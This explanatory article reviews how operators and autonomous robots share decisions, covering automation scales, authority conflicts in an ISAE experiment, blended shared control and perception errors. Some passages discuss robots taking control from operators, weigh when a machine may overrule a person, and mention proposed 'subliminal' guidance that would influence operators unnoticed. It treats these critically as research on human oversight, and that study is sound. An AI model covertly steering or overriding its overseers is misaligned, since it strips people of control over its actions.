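# Shared decision-making between operators and autonomous robots: perception errors, uncertainty assessment and the opacity of robot decisions

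## What operators and robots decide together

In shared decision-making between operators and autonomous robots, the machine computes some decisions about its own behaviour and a trained person makes others. The person may sit in the vehicle, in a control room or on another continent. Military drones, search robots, undersea vehicles, robot arms and robotaxis (taxis without a human driver) all work this way to some degree. Either party can misread a situation, and the other may not notice the mistake. Such systems can fail even in familiar situations. In November 2026, US regulators were investigating whether a software fix had worked, after continued reports of Waymo robotaxis illegally passing stopped school buses, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026).

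### The robot's loop and where a person can enter it

A rescue team might send a small tracked robot into a damaged building to look for survivors. The robot senses, interprets, decides and acts in a repeating loop. To sense, it uses a laser scanner to measure the distance to the walls, a camera to take pictures and a thermal sensor to register heat. Software then turns these readings into statements about the building, such as that the corridor is two metres wide and that the warm shape behind the door is probably a person. To decide, a program compares the available actions (enter the room, go on down the corridor, wait, send a picture to the operator) and selects one. The robot acts by turning its tracks, and the loop starts again with readings from the new position.

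In *Toward a Psychological Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*, Beer, Fisk and Rogers base their definition of robot autonomy on much the same sequence. They define it as the extent to which a robot can sense its surroundings, plan from what it senses and act towards a goal, with little or no external control. A person may set the goal. The paper also discusses a 2000 model by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, which lists four kinds of work that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out.

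The same list shows where a person can intervene. The rescue robot's operator might point the camera, mark the warm shape in the thermal picture as a radiator, order the robot into the room, or drive it there with a joystick. The choice matters because relabeling the radiator changes every later decision that depends on the label, without the operator having to steer. If the operator only steers the robot away, that corrects one movement but leaves the wrong label in the robot's map, and the program may send the robot straight back once the operator lets go.

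To share decisions with a robot, an operator needs situation awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley divided into three stages: perceiving what is around, understanding what it means and projecting what will probably happen next. An operator may see a dark patch on the floor ahead and not realise that it is a stairwell. Another may recognise the stairwell but not foresee that the robot will tip into it at its present speed. The operator also needs to be aware of the robot's own state. Tessier and Dehais (2012), in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, mention flight crews who do not notice that their autopilot has disconnected, so nobody is flying the aircraft.

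### Operators, users and the meaning of autonomy

Grinbaum, Chatila and colleagues (2017) define an operator as a professional who has some knowledge of how the robot works and takes part in its decisions. A user has no special knowledge of the robot. In a robotaxi service, for example, the passenger is a user and the employee who answers the car's requests from a remote centre is an operator. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard vocabulary for automated driving, instead applies "user" to every human role, including drivers and remote staff, and does not define "operator".

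Automation is the full or partial replacement of a function that a person used to carry out. Tessier and Dehais reserve autonomy for machines that assess situations and make decisions while they work. A washing machine is therefore only automated, as is a cruise missile, because people make all its choices before launch. A scouting robot is autonomous to the extent that it chooses its course based on what it finds. They also treat autonomy as relative to a particular person and goal. A rescue robot, for example, might avoid a wall without anyone's consent but need the operator's consent to declare a room empty.

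SAE International avoids the word "autonomous", partly because it hides whether a vehicle depends on outside parties for important functions. It prefers to call a vehicle with such a dependence "cooperative", a term that would suit most robots with operators. Tessier and Dehais give three reasons supervision remains necessary: algorithms cannot cope with situations outside their design, some decisions (in military settings, for instance) must remain with a human, and the operator must be able to take over. Operators also depend on the robot having some autonomy, because without any it would be helpless when the radio link failed or they turned to other tasks.

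### Remote assistance and remote driving

In remote assistance, a distant person gives a robot information or advice, but the robot still does all the driving or moving itself. SAE International gives the example of a driverless car that stops in front of an object that seems too large to drive over. An assistant looks through the car's cameras, recognises an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed. In another example, the assistant supplies a new path around unannounced roadworks, and the car steers and brakes itself along that path. In remote driving, a distant person directly steers, brakes or accelerates the vehicle in real time. The remote driver also watches for hazards and has authority to overrule the automated system.

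Industry and standards bodies distinguish remote assistance from remote driving. AVSC (2023), an industry consortium for automated vehicle safety, describes remote assistance as guidance, suggestions or recommendations without direct control of the vehicle. BSI (2023), the British standards body, excludes immediate safety-critical interventions from remote assistance. Definitions of a remote driver vary. Under SAE's definition, someone who stands beside a car and parks it with a button on the key fob is a remote driver, whereas BSI (2023) counts only people beyond line of sight of the vehicle. A proposed text for UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, which accompanies United Nations rules on automated driving, describes the subject as a developing area.

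The distinction establishes who drives, but driving is only part of the decision-making. The assistant who identifies the bag never touches the brakes, and under SAE's definition the car still performs the complete driving task. Yet the car started moving because of how the assistant interpreted a picture. If the bag had been full of bricks, the assistant's mistake would have led the car to hit it.

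### Scales of automation and their limits

The best-known attempt to put such arrangements in order comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of the remote control of undersea vehicles. Their scale has ten levels, which later authors usually give in a wording from 2000:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no assistance; the person takes all decisions and actions |
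| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives |
| 3 | Narrows the selection down to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one alternative |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the program so determines |
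| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

Some steps between levels matter more than others. At level 5 the robot waits for the operator's approval, but at level 6 it goes ahead unless the operator objects, so it will act even if the operator happens to be looking elsewhere. From level 7 upward, the operator learns of a decision only afterwards, if at all.

SAE's levels classify road vehicles by who drives and who takes over when the driving cannot continue. At Level 0 the driver does everything, even if the car can brake in an emergency. A Level 1 system controls either steering or speed for sustained periods, and a Level 2 system controls both. At both levels the driver watches the road and supervises the system. A Level 3 system does all the driving within the conditions it was designed for, such as slow motorway traffic. The person may stop watching the road but must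 respond when the system issues a request to intervene. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. A Level 4 system does not need a person to take over. If it fails or reaches the limits of the conditions it was designed for, it brings the car to a stable stop by itself, for instance on the hard shoulder. A robotaxi that serves a mapped part of a city without a driver is a Level 4 vehicle.

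It is hard to tell from either scale who is deciding at a given moment. SAE International acknowledges that manufacturers assign its levels based on design intent and that no set of tests could conclusively verify them. A person who falls asleep at the wheel of a Level 3 car is still the designated fallback. The level also doesn't always settle who prevails when the person and the system disagree. Systems up to Level 3 disengage at once when the person asks, but a Level 4 system "may delay" disengaging, so two Level 4 cars can respond differently to the same request.

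Tessier and Dehais criticize scales for robots more generally. They argue that roles cannot change within a level, that the levels are too few and too rigid to match the variety of situations in a mission, and that there are no rules for switching between levels. Suppose the rescue team has set its robot to level 5 for entering rooms, and the radio link drops while the corridor fills with smoke. The robot can wait for an approval that will not come, or it can act and report later, as at level 7. The scale describes both arrangements but does not specify when to switch from one to the other.

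A single number also merges functions that operator and robot may divide between them. Beer and colleagues point out that the 1978 scale deals mainly with choosing and acting and hardly with gathering or processing information. A drone may navigate by itself while a person interprets its pictures, and no single level describes both activities. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations*, a 2019 case study, repeats an older objection by Dekker and Woods that such lists treat automation as substitution, with machines taking over selected tasks in an otherwise fixed workflow. But a rescue worker who hands the driving to a robot takes on the new task of watching it.

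*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues against a single scale on which more automation has to mean less human control. It instead treats automation and human control as two separate dimensions and aims for high levels of both. The paper also cites Sheridan's remark from 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions "more seriously than were expected". *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) still sorted data-analysis software by the ten levels, and found only five in use. It also describes a tool, Voyager, whose successor moved down the scale so that people could edit its charts themselves. The scales remain a convenient shorthand for what a designer intends. But finding out who decides requires checking which party has authority over each function, meaning the power to control it at the other's expense, and checking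 again whenever conditions change.

### How CERNA framed the problem

CERNA, the French advisory commission on the ethics of research in information and communication technology, published a report on robotics in November 2014, which Grinbaum and colleagues later summarised in English. The report's recommendations address only researchers and engineers who are preparing, designing or carrying out a project. The commission declined to set new ethical standards because it thought rules based on current moral judgment might quickly become obsolete.

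The commission discussed shared decisions in the context of drones and surveillance robots, some of them armed. At the time, people operated or supervised these machines remotely. The commission thought it very likely that operators and robots would come to share the actual decisions, or that robots would make them alone. The risks it named included perception errors, poor uncertainty assessment, the difficulty of programming common-sense, contextual or moral judgment, and the opacity of the robot's decisions and actions to the operator.

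Each of these problems can arise in the rescue robot's loop. The robot makes a perception error when it mistakes the radiator for a person. Poor uncertainty assessment makes this error harder to catch, because the operator has little reason to check a detection reported with 99 per cent confidence. The robot lacks contextual judgment when it correctly identifies a survivor and records the position, but does not register that the survivor is waving it towards someone in worse condition. Its decisions are opaque when it turns round in the corridor and nothing on the screen shows the operator whether it has met an obstacle, lost its map or finished the search.

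CERNA recommends that researchers investigate how the operator and the robot can take over control from each other, and that they specify when such a takeover is permissible or mandatory. It leaves open when the machine should prevent an operator from retaking control, for example one impaired by workload, stress or emotions, and whether objective, quantifiable criteria for this exist. *On the Ethics of Research in Robotics* (Chatila, 2015), a set of slides on the report, notes that who controls what can change during a mission, which no level on a scale can express. It also states that a diminished operator cannot make good decisions, yet requires that human takeover always be possible. A designer cannot fully satisfy both concerns, because a robot that always yields will also yield to an operator who is unfit to control it.

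The recommendation on awareness is stricter. Researchers must ensure that the robot makes no decisions without the operator's knowledge and that the operator is never mistaken about the robot's state. A robot that selects actions faster than anyone can read them cannot literally meet the first requirement. A workable reading would cover only decisions that change what the robot is about to do or what the operator has to do. Knowledge alone may not be enough, since the commission also warns of a "trust bias", an operator's excessive confidence in the robot's decision-making, and of a "moral buffer", the tendency to disengage morally from what the robot does.

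In its recommendation on programming limits, CERNA asks researchers to evaluate the software that handles perception, interpretation and decision-making, and to state its limits openly. They should say how faithfully its models represent reality, what the models assume and which criteria the program uses to compute a decision. A related recommendation covers situations that look alike, especially when the software's interpretation is the only basis for what follows. Chatila gives the gravest example, telling combatants from non-combatants, and adds that researchers should qualify uncertainties and explain the robot's decisions to the operator.

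The commission treats predictability as a property of the robot and operator as one system. The analysis should cover uncertainty in every interpretation and action, possible failures of either the robot or the operator, and every state the system can reach. Ten components that can each work or fail already give 1,024 combinations, without counting the operator's condition or the state of the building. In an open environment, engineers will therefore have to group states and argue that the groups cover what matters.

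Traceability is the more practical demand. Researchers should build tracing tools into the robot at the design stage so that malfunctions can be analysed and liability established after damage, injury or loss. The tools should give experts, operators and users explanations suited to their level, even if only partial ones. If the rescue robot used its last battery charge on the radiator, an investigator would need more than a record of motor commands. They would also need the thermal image, the label and confidence the software assigned to it, and what the operator's screen showed at the time.

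## How control is held, passed and blended

An operator and a robot can take turns at the controls, or software can combine their commands into one motion. If they take turns, the designer has to decide who may take control from whom and what happens when both try to take it. If software combines their commands, the designer has to decide how much weight each one gets. Many systems base that weight on a guess, which can be wrong, about what the operator is trying to do.

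### Who can take control from whom

Tessier and Dehais define authority for one resource and one pair of agents at a time. A resource can be physical, such as the steering or the battery, or abstract, such as a task or a safety distance. Authority has three grades. With access, a rescue robot can use the steering to reach a goal. With pre-emptability, it can take the steering from the operator as soon as it needs to. A control guarantee also ensures that the operator will not take the steering back.

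One agent's gain in authority is the other's loss. If the robot obtains a control guarantee, for example, the operator loses pre-emptability. For the steering, this leaves six possible states:

| Operator has | Robot has | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-emptability | No access | Only the operator can steer, even if the operator leaves the steering idle |
| Pre-emptability | Access | The operator can take the steering at any time; the robot must wait for it |
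| Access | Access | Whoever is steering continues until they let go |
| Pre-emptability | Pre-emptability | Each can take the steering from the other at any time |
| Access | Pre-emptability | The robot can take the steering at any time; the operator must wait for it |
| No access | Pre-emptability | Only the robot can steer, even if it leaves the steering idle |

Tessier and Dehais distinguish cooperation, where each agent must wait for the other to release control (access only), from competition, where each can take control from the other (pre-empt). Cooperation is orderly, but an operator who sees the robot heading for a stairwell has to wait for it to release the steering. Under competition, suppose the robot turns back because its battery is low, while the operator wants to look behind a door. The operator takes the steering with the joystick, and the robot's program takes it back a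 moment later. No rule settles who keeps it, so the two can go on overriding each other while the battery drains.

Mercier, Tessier and Dehais (2010), in *Authority sharing in human-robot systems*, describe software that would let a robot detect such conflicts. It represents the robot's plan as a graph of dependencies. For example, the robot must navigate to reach a point on the map, and to navigate it needs energy, a known position, the steering and a safe distance from obstacles. A conflict can arise when the robot loses a resource the plan still depends on, such as battery power, or when two agents try to use something that only one can use at a time. The software first looks for a new plan that keeps the existing goals and leaves authority unchanged. If it finds none, it may change who has authority over what, and as a last resort it gives up one or more goals.

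### Who may change the division

The division of control may need to change during a mission. In adaptive autonomy, only the machine can change how much it does by itself, for instance by asking for help when it gets stuck. It can react faster than a person, and designers can define its behaviour well for tasks they know in advance. But Tessier and Dehais point out that operators cannot choose to take over, even if they believe the machine is doing something wrong.

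In adjustable autonomy, only the operator can change the robot's level of autonomy. The operator can foresee trouble and step in before the robot detects it, but performance suffers when the operator reacts slowly or makes the wrong change.

In mixed initiative, both the operator and the robot can change how control is divided. This seems the best approach to Tessier and Dehais, provided that designers tune it properly. One system they review gives each task to whichever party has done it better on average, but these averages combine very different situations. Another lets people and machines compare their decisions and detect inconsistencies, but doesn't specify whose decision takes priority when they disagree. Without such a rule, the operator and the robot can easily end up competing for control.

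Tessier and Dehais also object that designers often treat the operator as an infallible last resort. They and their colleagues tested what happens when a robot changes the division of control while its operator is busy.

### An authority conflict in the laboratory

At ISAE, the French aeronautical and space institute, participants supervised a ground robot from a distance as it searched for targets. The robot navigated, avoided obstacles and detected targets by itself. Whenever the robot found a target, the operator had to take manual control to identify it precisely. While the operator did so, an experimenter triggered a fake battery failure, which started a safety procedure that sent the robot back to base.

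On the operator's screen, the battery icon went from green to orange, the control mode blinked twice as it changed from "manual" to "supervised", and "Back to base" appeared in green. An eye tracker recorded where the operator looked, and a second device recorded their heartbeat.

Tessier and Dehais report that nine of the 13 participants did not realise what the robot was doing. These participants kept trying to identify the target while the robot kept trying to go home, and each could pre-empt the other's steering. Tessier and Dehais attribute the participants' failure to notice to attentional tunnelling, an excessive focus on one display or task that shuts out any information that might call that focus into question. They report that these participants had not seen the relevant parts of the screen.

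The earlier account by Mercier and colleagues gives slightly different totals, with 10 of 14 participants persisting. Three of the ten looked at none of the alarms, and the other seven looked at one or two but did not understand what was happening. Two of those seven saw the mode change and the return message but not the battery icon, and they had not understood the conflict after 50 seconds. The four participants who did understand took between 6 and 35 seconds. All four had looked at the battery icon, which showed why the robot had changed its plan, and at least one other alarm, which showed that the plan had changed. The sample is small, but a glance at a warning does not seem to be enough.

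In a second experiment, the software replaced the video the operator was concentrating on with the message "Battery failure, robot returning to base" for four seconds. Nine of 11 participants gave control back immediately (10 of 12 in the earlier account). The other two said they had understood the conflict but thought they had time to continue before the battery ran out.

Tessier and Dehais explain that another alarm only adds information, which is of little use to someone who cannot disengage from a task. Removing the picture forces the operator to disengage. But the message also gave both the cause and the robot's plan, which none of the original alarms did, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the interruption from that of the explanation. Removing the picture also means that, for four seconds, an operator who is driving by video cannot see where the robot is going.

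Aviation psychologists call it automation surprise when an autopilot does not behave as the crew expects. The ISAE experiment shows how this can develop. The operators had taken control for a good reason and had no cause to think they had lost it. To them, a robot turning away from the target would seem to be responding badly to the joystick, and they would naturally concentrate harder on steering, leaving less attention for the alarms that would explain the problem. Tessier and Dehais describe a vicious circle in which the conflict narrows the operator's attention, the operator understands the situation less well, and the conflict continues. They cite a report in which the BEA, the French air accident investigator, attributed more than 40 per cent of casualties in light aircraft crashes to attentional tunnelling.

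### When a machine may overrule its operator

A machine can overrule a person by taking control away or by refusing to give it up. On some aircraft, the autopilot can already take over if the crew are about to leave the flight domain, the range of conditions in which the aircraft can fly safely. Mercier and colleagues give a similar example of a ground robot whose operator, steering by hand, brings it too close to an obstacle. The robot temporarily gains pre-emptability over the steering and the operator then loses it, which lets the robot steer away. Both can pre-empt between these two steps, so the second has to follow at once.

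An override is easiest to defend when the robot can measure the limit the operator is about to break and there is no time to ask. An imminent collision meets both conditions. The staged battery failure met only the first, because the robot could measure the charge but had time to explain itself. The two participants who kept control had a reason that the robot could not have known. A clear message was enough to persuade nearly everyone else to give up control.

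A robot can misapply even a measurable limit. If it mistakes a hanging plastic sheet for a wall, a rule against collisions will stop the operator from driving it through, even though the operator can see that the sheet is plastic. The operator then needs a way to contest the robot's measurement. A lost radio link is a simpler case, because the robot has to act alone until the link returns.

Overriding operators because they are unfit is harder to justify. CERNA left open whether objective criteria for unfitness exist. Tessier and Dehais combine gaze and heart-rate measurements into an estimate of attentional tunnelling. They show results for two participants, and both times the estimate matched what the experimenters had observed. That is encouraging for a warning system but weak evidence for taking control away from someone. They also suggest investigating "subliminal" guidance that would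 influence operators without disturbing them. Such guidance would be hard to reconcile with CERNA's demand that the robot make no decisions without the operator's knowledge.

### Blending two commands

In shared control, neither party has to take the steering from the other. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, describe the combined command as a weighted average of the operator's input and the robot's own proposal:

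u = (1 − a) u_human + a u_robot

Here u_human is the movement the operator commands, for instance with a joystick, and u_robot is the movement the robot predicts the operator wants. The number a, between 0 and 1, is the robot's share of control. At 0 the operator has ordinary remote control, and at 1 the operator's command has no effect. Many older methods are special cases. A robot that takes over to complete a grasp switches a from 0 to 1, while an artificial force that pushes the arm away from obstacles corresponds to a fixed value of a between 0 and 1.

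To propose a useful movement, the robot has to infer the operator's goal. It usually does so with Bayes' rule, which updates the probability of each goal after each input:

p(goal | input) = p(input | goal) × p(goal) / (the sum of p(input | g) × p(g) over all goals g)

Suppose a robot arm stands in front of a cup and a bottle, which are equally likely targets at first. The operator pushes the joystick roughly towards the cup. The robot's model gives this input a likelihood of 0.6 if the operator wants the cup and 0.2 if the operator wants the bottle. The probability of the cup is then 0.6 × 0.5 / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.75. A second input with the same likelihoods raises it to 0.6 × 0.75 / (0.6 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25) = 0.9. Each input multiplies the odds of the cup by three, from 1:1 to 3:1 and then 9:1.

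The robot also needs a rule that turns this belief into a share of control. A simple rule for two goals is a = 2p − 1, where a is the robot's share and p is the probability of the more likely goal. The robot gives no help when the goals are equally likely. Its share is 0.5 after the first input and 0.8 after the second.

To calculate the likelihoods, Dragan and Srinivasa assume that operators roughly minimise some quantity, such as path length, and that a path becomes exponentially less likely as that quantity increases. In a simplified version, the robot calculates how much longer the route to each goal through the current position is than the best direct route from the start. If the detour adds 1 unit for the cup and 3 for the bottle, the cup gets a weight of e⁻¹ (0.37) and the bottle e⁻³ (0.05). With equal priors, the probability of the cup is about 0.88. Because this method takes the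 starting point into account, it can identify a distant target earlier than a method that picks the nearest object.

The rule for setting the robot's share of control, a, matters as much as the inference about the operator's goal. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) uses entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the goals, to shift control gradually between operator and robot. With two goals, entropy is 1 bit at 50:50 and 0.47 bits at 90:10. If a were one minus the entropy, it would be 0.53 at 90 per cent, compared with 0.8 under the simple rule, so the operator would have more than twice as much control for the same belief.

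### When the inferred goal is wrong

Suppose the operator wants the bottle after all, and pushed towards the cup only to get round a jug. The robot now has a 0.8 share of control and the operator has 0.2. The operator pushes towards the bottle at 10 centimetres per second, while the robot commands the same speed in the opposite direction, towards the cup. Until the robot revises its belief about the operator's goal, the arm moves towards the cup at 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 centimetres per second.

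If the likelihoods are now reversed, one contrary input brings the probability of the cup back to 0.75 and the robot's share to 0.5. The two commands cancel out and the arm stops. The arm fully follows the operator's command only after a second contrary input, which brings the robot's share to zero. Two inputs are enough here, but ten inputs towards the cup would have raised the odds to 59,049:1, and it would take ten contrary inputs to bring the odds back to even.

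A robot can also reinforce its own mistake about the operator's goal. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) warn in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* that this can happen when the robot infers the goal from the arm's movement, because the robot causes part of that movement. If it helps the arm towards a cup and then treats the new position as evidence that the operator wants the cup, it becomes more confident without any new information from the operator. Their system avoids this by using only the operator's inputs as evidence.

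Bayes' rule can also mislead when the true goal is missing from the list. If the operator wants a sponge behind the cup and the robot's list contains only the cup and the bottle, the probability of the cup will still climb to 0.9. Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, use a language model to keep proposing new goals as the scene changes. If, for every goal on the list, the operator's input points away from the action the robot would take, the robot returns full control to the operator.

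The system has several other safeguards. It caps each goal's probability at 0.95, so in the example above three contrary inputs would be enough to make the bottle the more likely target. The robot helps only when it gives a goal a probability above 0.8, and its share of control is then only 0.1. The arm in the example would therefore move towards the bottle at 8 centimetres per second despite the robot's opposing command. In a study with 12 participants, success rates and completion times were similar to those for unassisted remote control, but participants spent less time using the joystick. Eleven of the 12 preferred the new system. Participants complained that one of the alternatives "often resisted their inputs" and that another kept interrupting them with wrong predictions.

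Dragan and Srinivasa measured how much time is lost when a robot wrongly guesses the operator's target. Eight students moved a robot arm by moving their own bodies, and tried to grasp the farther of two objects. In some trials the robot knew the target, and in others it first assumed the target was the nearer object. A "timid" version never took full control, while an "aggressive" one did so as soon as its confidence passed a threshold. Tasks took about 28 seconds on average, and those in which the robot was wrong took 30.1 seconds longer than those in which it was right. The researchers calculated that aggressive help would save time overall only if the robot was wrong in fewer than 16 per cent of cases, though that figure is rough because so few people took part.

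In *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013), participants usually noticed when the aggressive robot headed for the wrong object and fought to regain control. This lowered the robot's confidence and made it follow them again. When the robot was right, some participants followed its movements without realising that they were no longer in control. They were content but would have had difficulty noticing a later mistake. Dragan and Srinivasa concluded that the robot's share of control should depend on its confidence in itself and in the person, and even on who that person is.

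Another approach is to skip the inference and look only at whether the two commands agree. In *SAPS*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) blended an operator's commands with those of a large pretrained robot model that turns camera images and verbal instructions into movements, and compared three rules for sharing control. The first gave each side half the control whenever the operator touched the joystick, and the second gave the operator all of it. The third set the robot's share, a, by the angle θ between the two commands: a = 1 / (1 + e^(−6 cos θ)). The robot's share is almost 1 when the commands point the same way, 0.5 when they are at right angles and almost 0 when they are opposed.

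In simulation, the fixed half-and-half rule succeeded in 44 per cent of trials, no better than remote control alone. It also did not reduce participants' reported workload, which the researchers say was probably because one task required sustained movement in the opposite direction to the model's commands. The agreement rule succeeded in 75 per cent of trials and full takeover in 65.5 per cent. On a real arm, full takeover succeeded most often, at 77.4 per cent, compared with 67.2 for agreement, 64.3 for half-and-half and 34.5 for remote control. The model succeeded in only 8.3 per cent of trials on its own, so these results come from a robot that needed a lot of correction. They still suggest that a fixed average is a poor choice when the operator and the model give opposing commands.

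People also change their minds halfway through a task. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) included trials in which participants switched from one piece of stationery to another or alternated between them. Such switching makes the robot's confidence in its predictions rise and fall, and its help can vary with that confidence.

### Helping before the goal is clear

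Javdani and colleagues raise two objections to blending. First, the average of two sensible commands can be disastrous. If the operator steers left round a post and the robot steers right, either command would avoid the post, but their average leads straight into it. Second, a blending robot normally doesn't help until it is confident which single goal the operator is pursuing. In a cluttered scene, this may not happen until the operator has nearly finished.

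They propose planning under uncertainty instead. The robot keeps a probability for every goal and estimates, for each movement it could make, how much effort would remain under each goal. It then picks the movement m that minimises the expected total:

sum over goals g of p(g) × Q_g(m)

Q_g(m) is the expected remaining cost if the goal is g and the robot adds movement m to the operator's own input. Suppose the cup is ahead and to the left, the bottle is ahead and to the right, and each is equally likely to be the goal. A blending robot with a = 2p − 1 does nothing, because p = 1/2 makes a = 0. The planner moves the arm forward, which brings it closer to both objects, and doesn't choose between left and right until the operator's inputs make one goal more likely.

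An exact solution would take too much computation, so the system assumes that it will learn the true goal at the next step. This makes the calculation fast enough to run 50 times a second. Under this assumption, the robot never moves just to find out what the operator wants, which suits a setting where the operator supplies input continuously. The method also assumes that the operator has one fixed goal.

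Javdani and colleagues compared the two approaches in a feeding task, in which people used a joystick to position a robot-held fork above one of three pieces of food. They recruited 23 participants and analysed data from 22. The blending system's estimate of the goal was below its confidence threshold 69 per cent of the time, and took 29.4 seconds on average to reach it. By then people had already done the hardest part, turning the fork to point downwards. Blending was no better than unassisted control in success rate, time or the number of times people switched joystick modes. The planner did better than blending on all three measures, and participants preferred it.

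In a simpler grasping task with ten participants, the planner was faster and required less joystick movement than blending, but people felt less in control. One complained that it seemed to have "a mind of its own". On average, participants preferred blending, though the difference was not statistically significant. In the feeding task, the robot sometimes identified the piece of food the person wanted but slightly misjudged its position, so the planner pulled the fork back to the wrong place while the person was trying to correct it.

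### When the robot doubts its own abilities

Li, Bowman and Zhang (2020), in *A General Arbitration Model for Robust Human-Robot Shared Control*, trace researchers' opposite rules for sharing control to two kinds of uncertainty. Some researchers raise the robot's share as it approaches a target, because the operator's intention becomes clearer, while others lower it, because small errors in sensing and movement matter more at close range. Li and colleagues model the two kinds of uncertainty separately and combine them, so that a robot with a reliable estimate of the goal can still leave the last few millimetres to the operator.

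*Uncertainty-based Arbitration of Human-Machine Shared Control* (Owan, Garbini and Devasia, 2015) reports an early, Boeing-supported experiment with the second rule. A robot arm had to put a peg into a hole whose exact position was uncertain. The researchers set the robot's share of control to one minus the probability of failure, calculated from the distance to the expected surface and the uncertainty about the surface's position. With a standard deviation of 10 millimetres, the robot's share was 0.98 at 20 millimetres from the surface, 0.84 at 10 millimetres and 0.5 at the surface. The hand controller also gave the operator a guiding force, which weakened as the robot's share fell.

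Working alone, the robot failed more than half the time once the hole was more than 6 millimetres from its expected position. With shared control, every attempt succeeded with errors of up to 30 millimetres, the largest tested. The average time rose by 28 per cent, from 4.52 to 5.79 seconds. These results come from 70 runs in each condition, with a single practised operator. The autonomous robot followed a fixed path without visual feedback, whereas the operator had a live camera picture. Much of the gain may therefore have come from the visual feedback, which a robot could use without an operator.

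In the experiment, variable shares also caused control to switch rapidly back and forth between the operator and the robot when they disagreed strongly near the surface. The researchers fixed this with a filter that smoothed changes in the share over about 0.08 seconds, slightly faster than a human reflex.

Lee, Balachandran and colleagues (2026), in *SPIRIT*, apply a similar idea to a robot whose perception relies on deep learning. SPIRIT is an arm on a platform that hangs from a cable and steadies itself with propellers. Its intended uses include closing valves and moving inspection robots in refineries, where people would be at risk. The robot compares its 3D sensor readings with a digital model of the site to work out where the valve is, and estimates how uncertain that position is. If the uncertainty is below a threshold, robot and operator each have half the control, and the robot's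 half acts as a force that guides the arm towards the valve. Above the threshold, the robot's share drops to zero and the operator works by remote control. (The paper's own symbol α stands for the operator's share, so it takes the values ½ and 1.)

The operator uses a second robot arm as a hand controller and feels the forces through it. A headset shows camera images, a 3D view, how control is currently divided and how confident the robot is. The operator can also change the division of control with a foot pedal, which makes this a mixed-initiative system. Because the headset shows each change of authority and the confidence behind it, the operator has a better chance of understanding the change than the ISAE participants had.

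Fifteen people with little or no experience of remote control used the system to grasp a valve they could not see directly. With an ordinary monitor and no guidance, 13 succeeded, in 160 seconds on average. With the headset and force feedback but no guidance, 14 succeeded, in 149 seconds. With the full system, including guidance, all 15 succeeded, in 62 seconds. Most of the time saved therefore came from the robot's guidance.

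The researchers then tested what happens when perception fails. In one version, the guidance could not switch itself off. To avoid breaking the hardware, they simulated a failure by making the guidance oscillate ten times a second with an amplitude of 10 centimetres. Only 6 of the 15 participants completed the task, and the average time was 335 seconds. With the normal version, which turned the guidance off when its uncertainty rose, all 15 succeeded in an average of 78 seconds.

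This is good evidence for withdrawing help when the robot detects that something is wrong. But the failures were large and artificial, and violent shaking is easy for an operator to notice. A steady pull towards the wrong valve would be much harder to recognise. If the robot's uncertainty estimate stayed low, SPIRIT would keep half the control while it was wrong. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the system still needs testing outdoors and with naturally occurring failures. SPIRIT also depends on the operator being able to do the job by remote control alone once the guidance stops, which will not be possible for some tasks.

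## How robots misread a situation

SPIRIT hands control back to its operator when its uncertainty estimate rises. Many perception errors (mistakes in detecting, classifying, tracking or interpreting what the sensors record) trigger no such warning. A robot can misread a scene even when its sensors work and its software runs as designed. Investigators have to follow the data from the sensor to the decision to find where such an error began.

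### The perception chain

Engineers often divide perception into steps, each of which uses the results of earlier ones:

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Light, heat, laser reflections, radio echoes | Images, distances, speeds | Smoke, glare or an obstruction hides part of the scene |
| Detection | Images and distances | Regions that seem to contain an object | The software misses an object or reports one that isn't there |
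| Classification | One such region | A label, such as "person", with a confidence score | The label is wrong or keeps changing |
| Tracking | Objects from successive moments | A history of each object's position and speed | The history breaks off or gets attached to another object |
| Prediction | Histories, often with a map | Likely paths over the next few seconds | The object moves in a way the software does not allow for |
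| Scene interpretation | All of the above | A reading of the whole, such as "this lane is closed" | Every object is right but the meaning is wrong |

Poor sensor data can sometimes be measured directly. Ruan, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Semantics-based Situational Awareness during Mobile Robot Deployments*, convert the noise in a search robot's laser map into a score between 0 and 1:

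S = 1 / (1 + e^(−5(v − 1)))

Here v is the variance of the noise. The score is 0.5 when v is 1 and 0.88 when v is 1.4, roughly the level at which the robot's navigation halted in tests. An operator who sees the score rise knows to distrust the map. But the score only measures noise, so it would not rise if a clean scan missed a survivor behind a cupboard.

The designer of a detection system has to trade missed targets against false alarms. Suppose a building contains five survivors and 200 other warm objects. With a strict threshold, a rescue robot might report four of the survivors and 2 per cent of the other objects, which gives the operator eight reports to check. With a looser threshold, it might report all five survivors and 10 per cent of the other objects, which gives the operator 25. Repeated looks help only if the misses are random. A detector that randomly misses a person in one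 image out of ten will miss them three times running only once in a thousand, but if a dusty blanket covers the person, the detector may miss them every time.

Classification software usually picks from a fixed list of labels, so an object that fits none of them well may get a poor label or switch between several. The label's confidence score can be wrong too.

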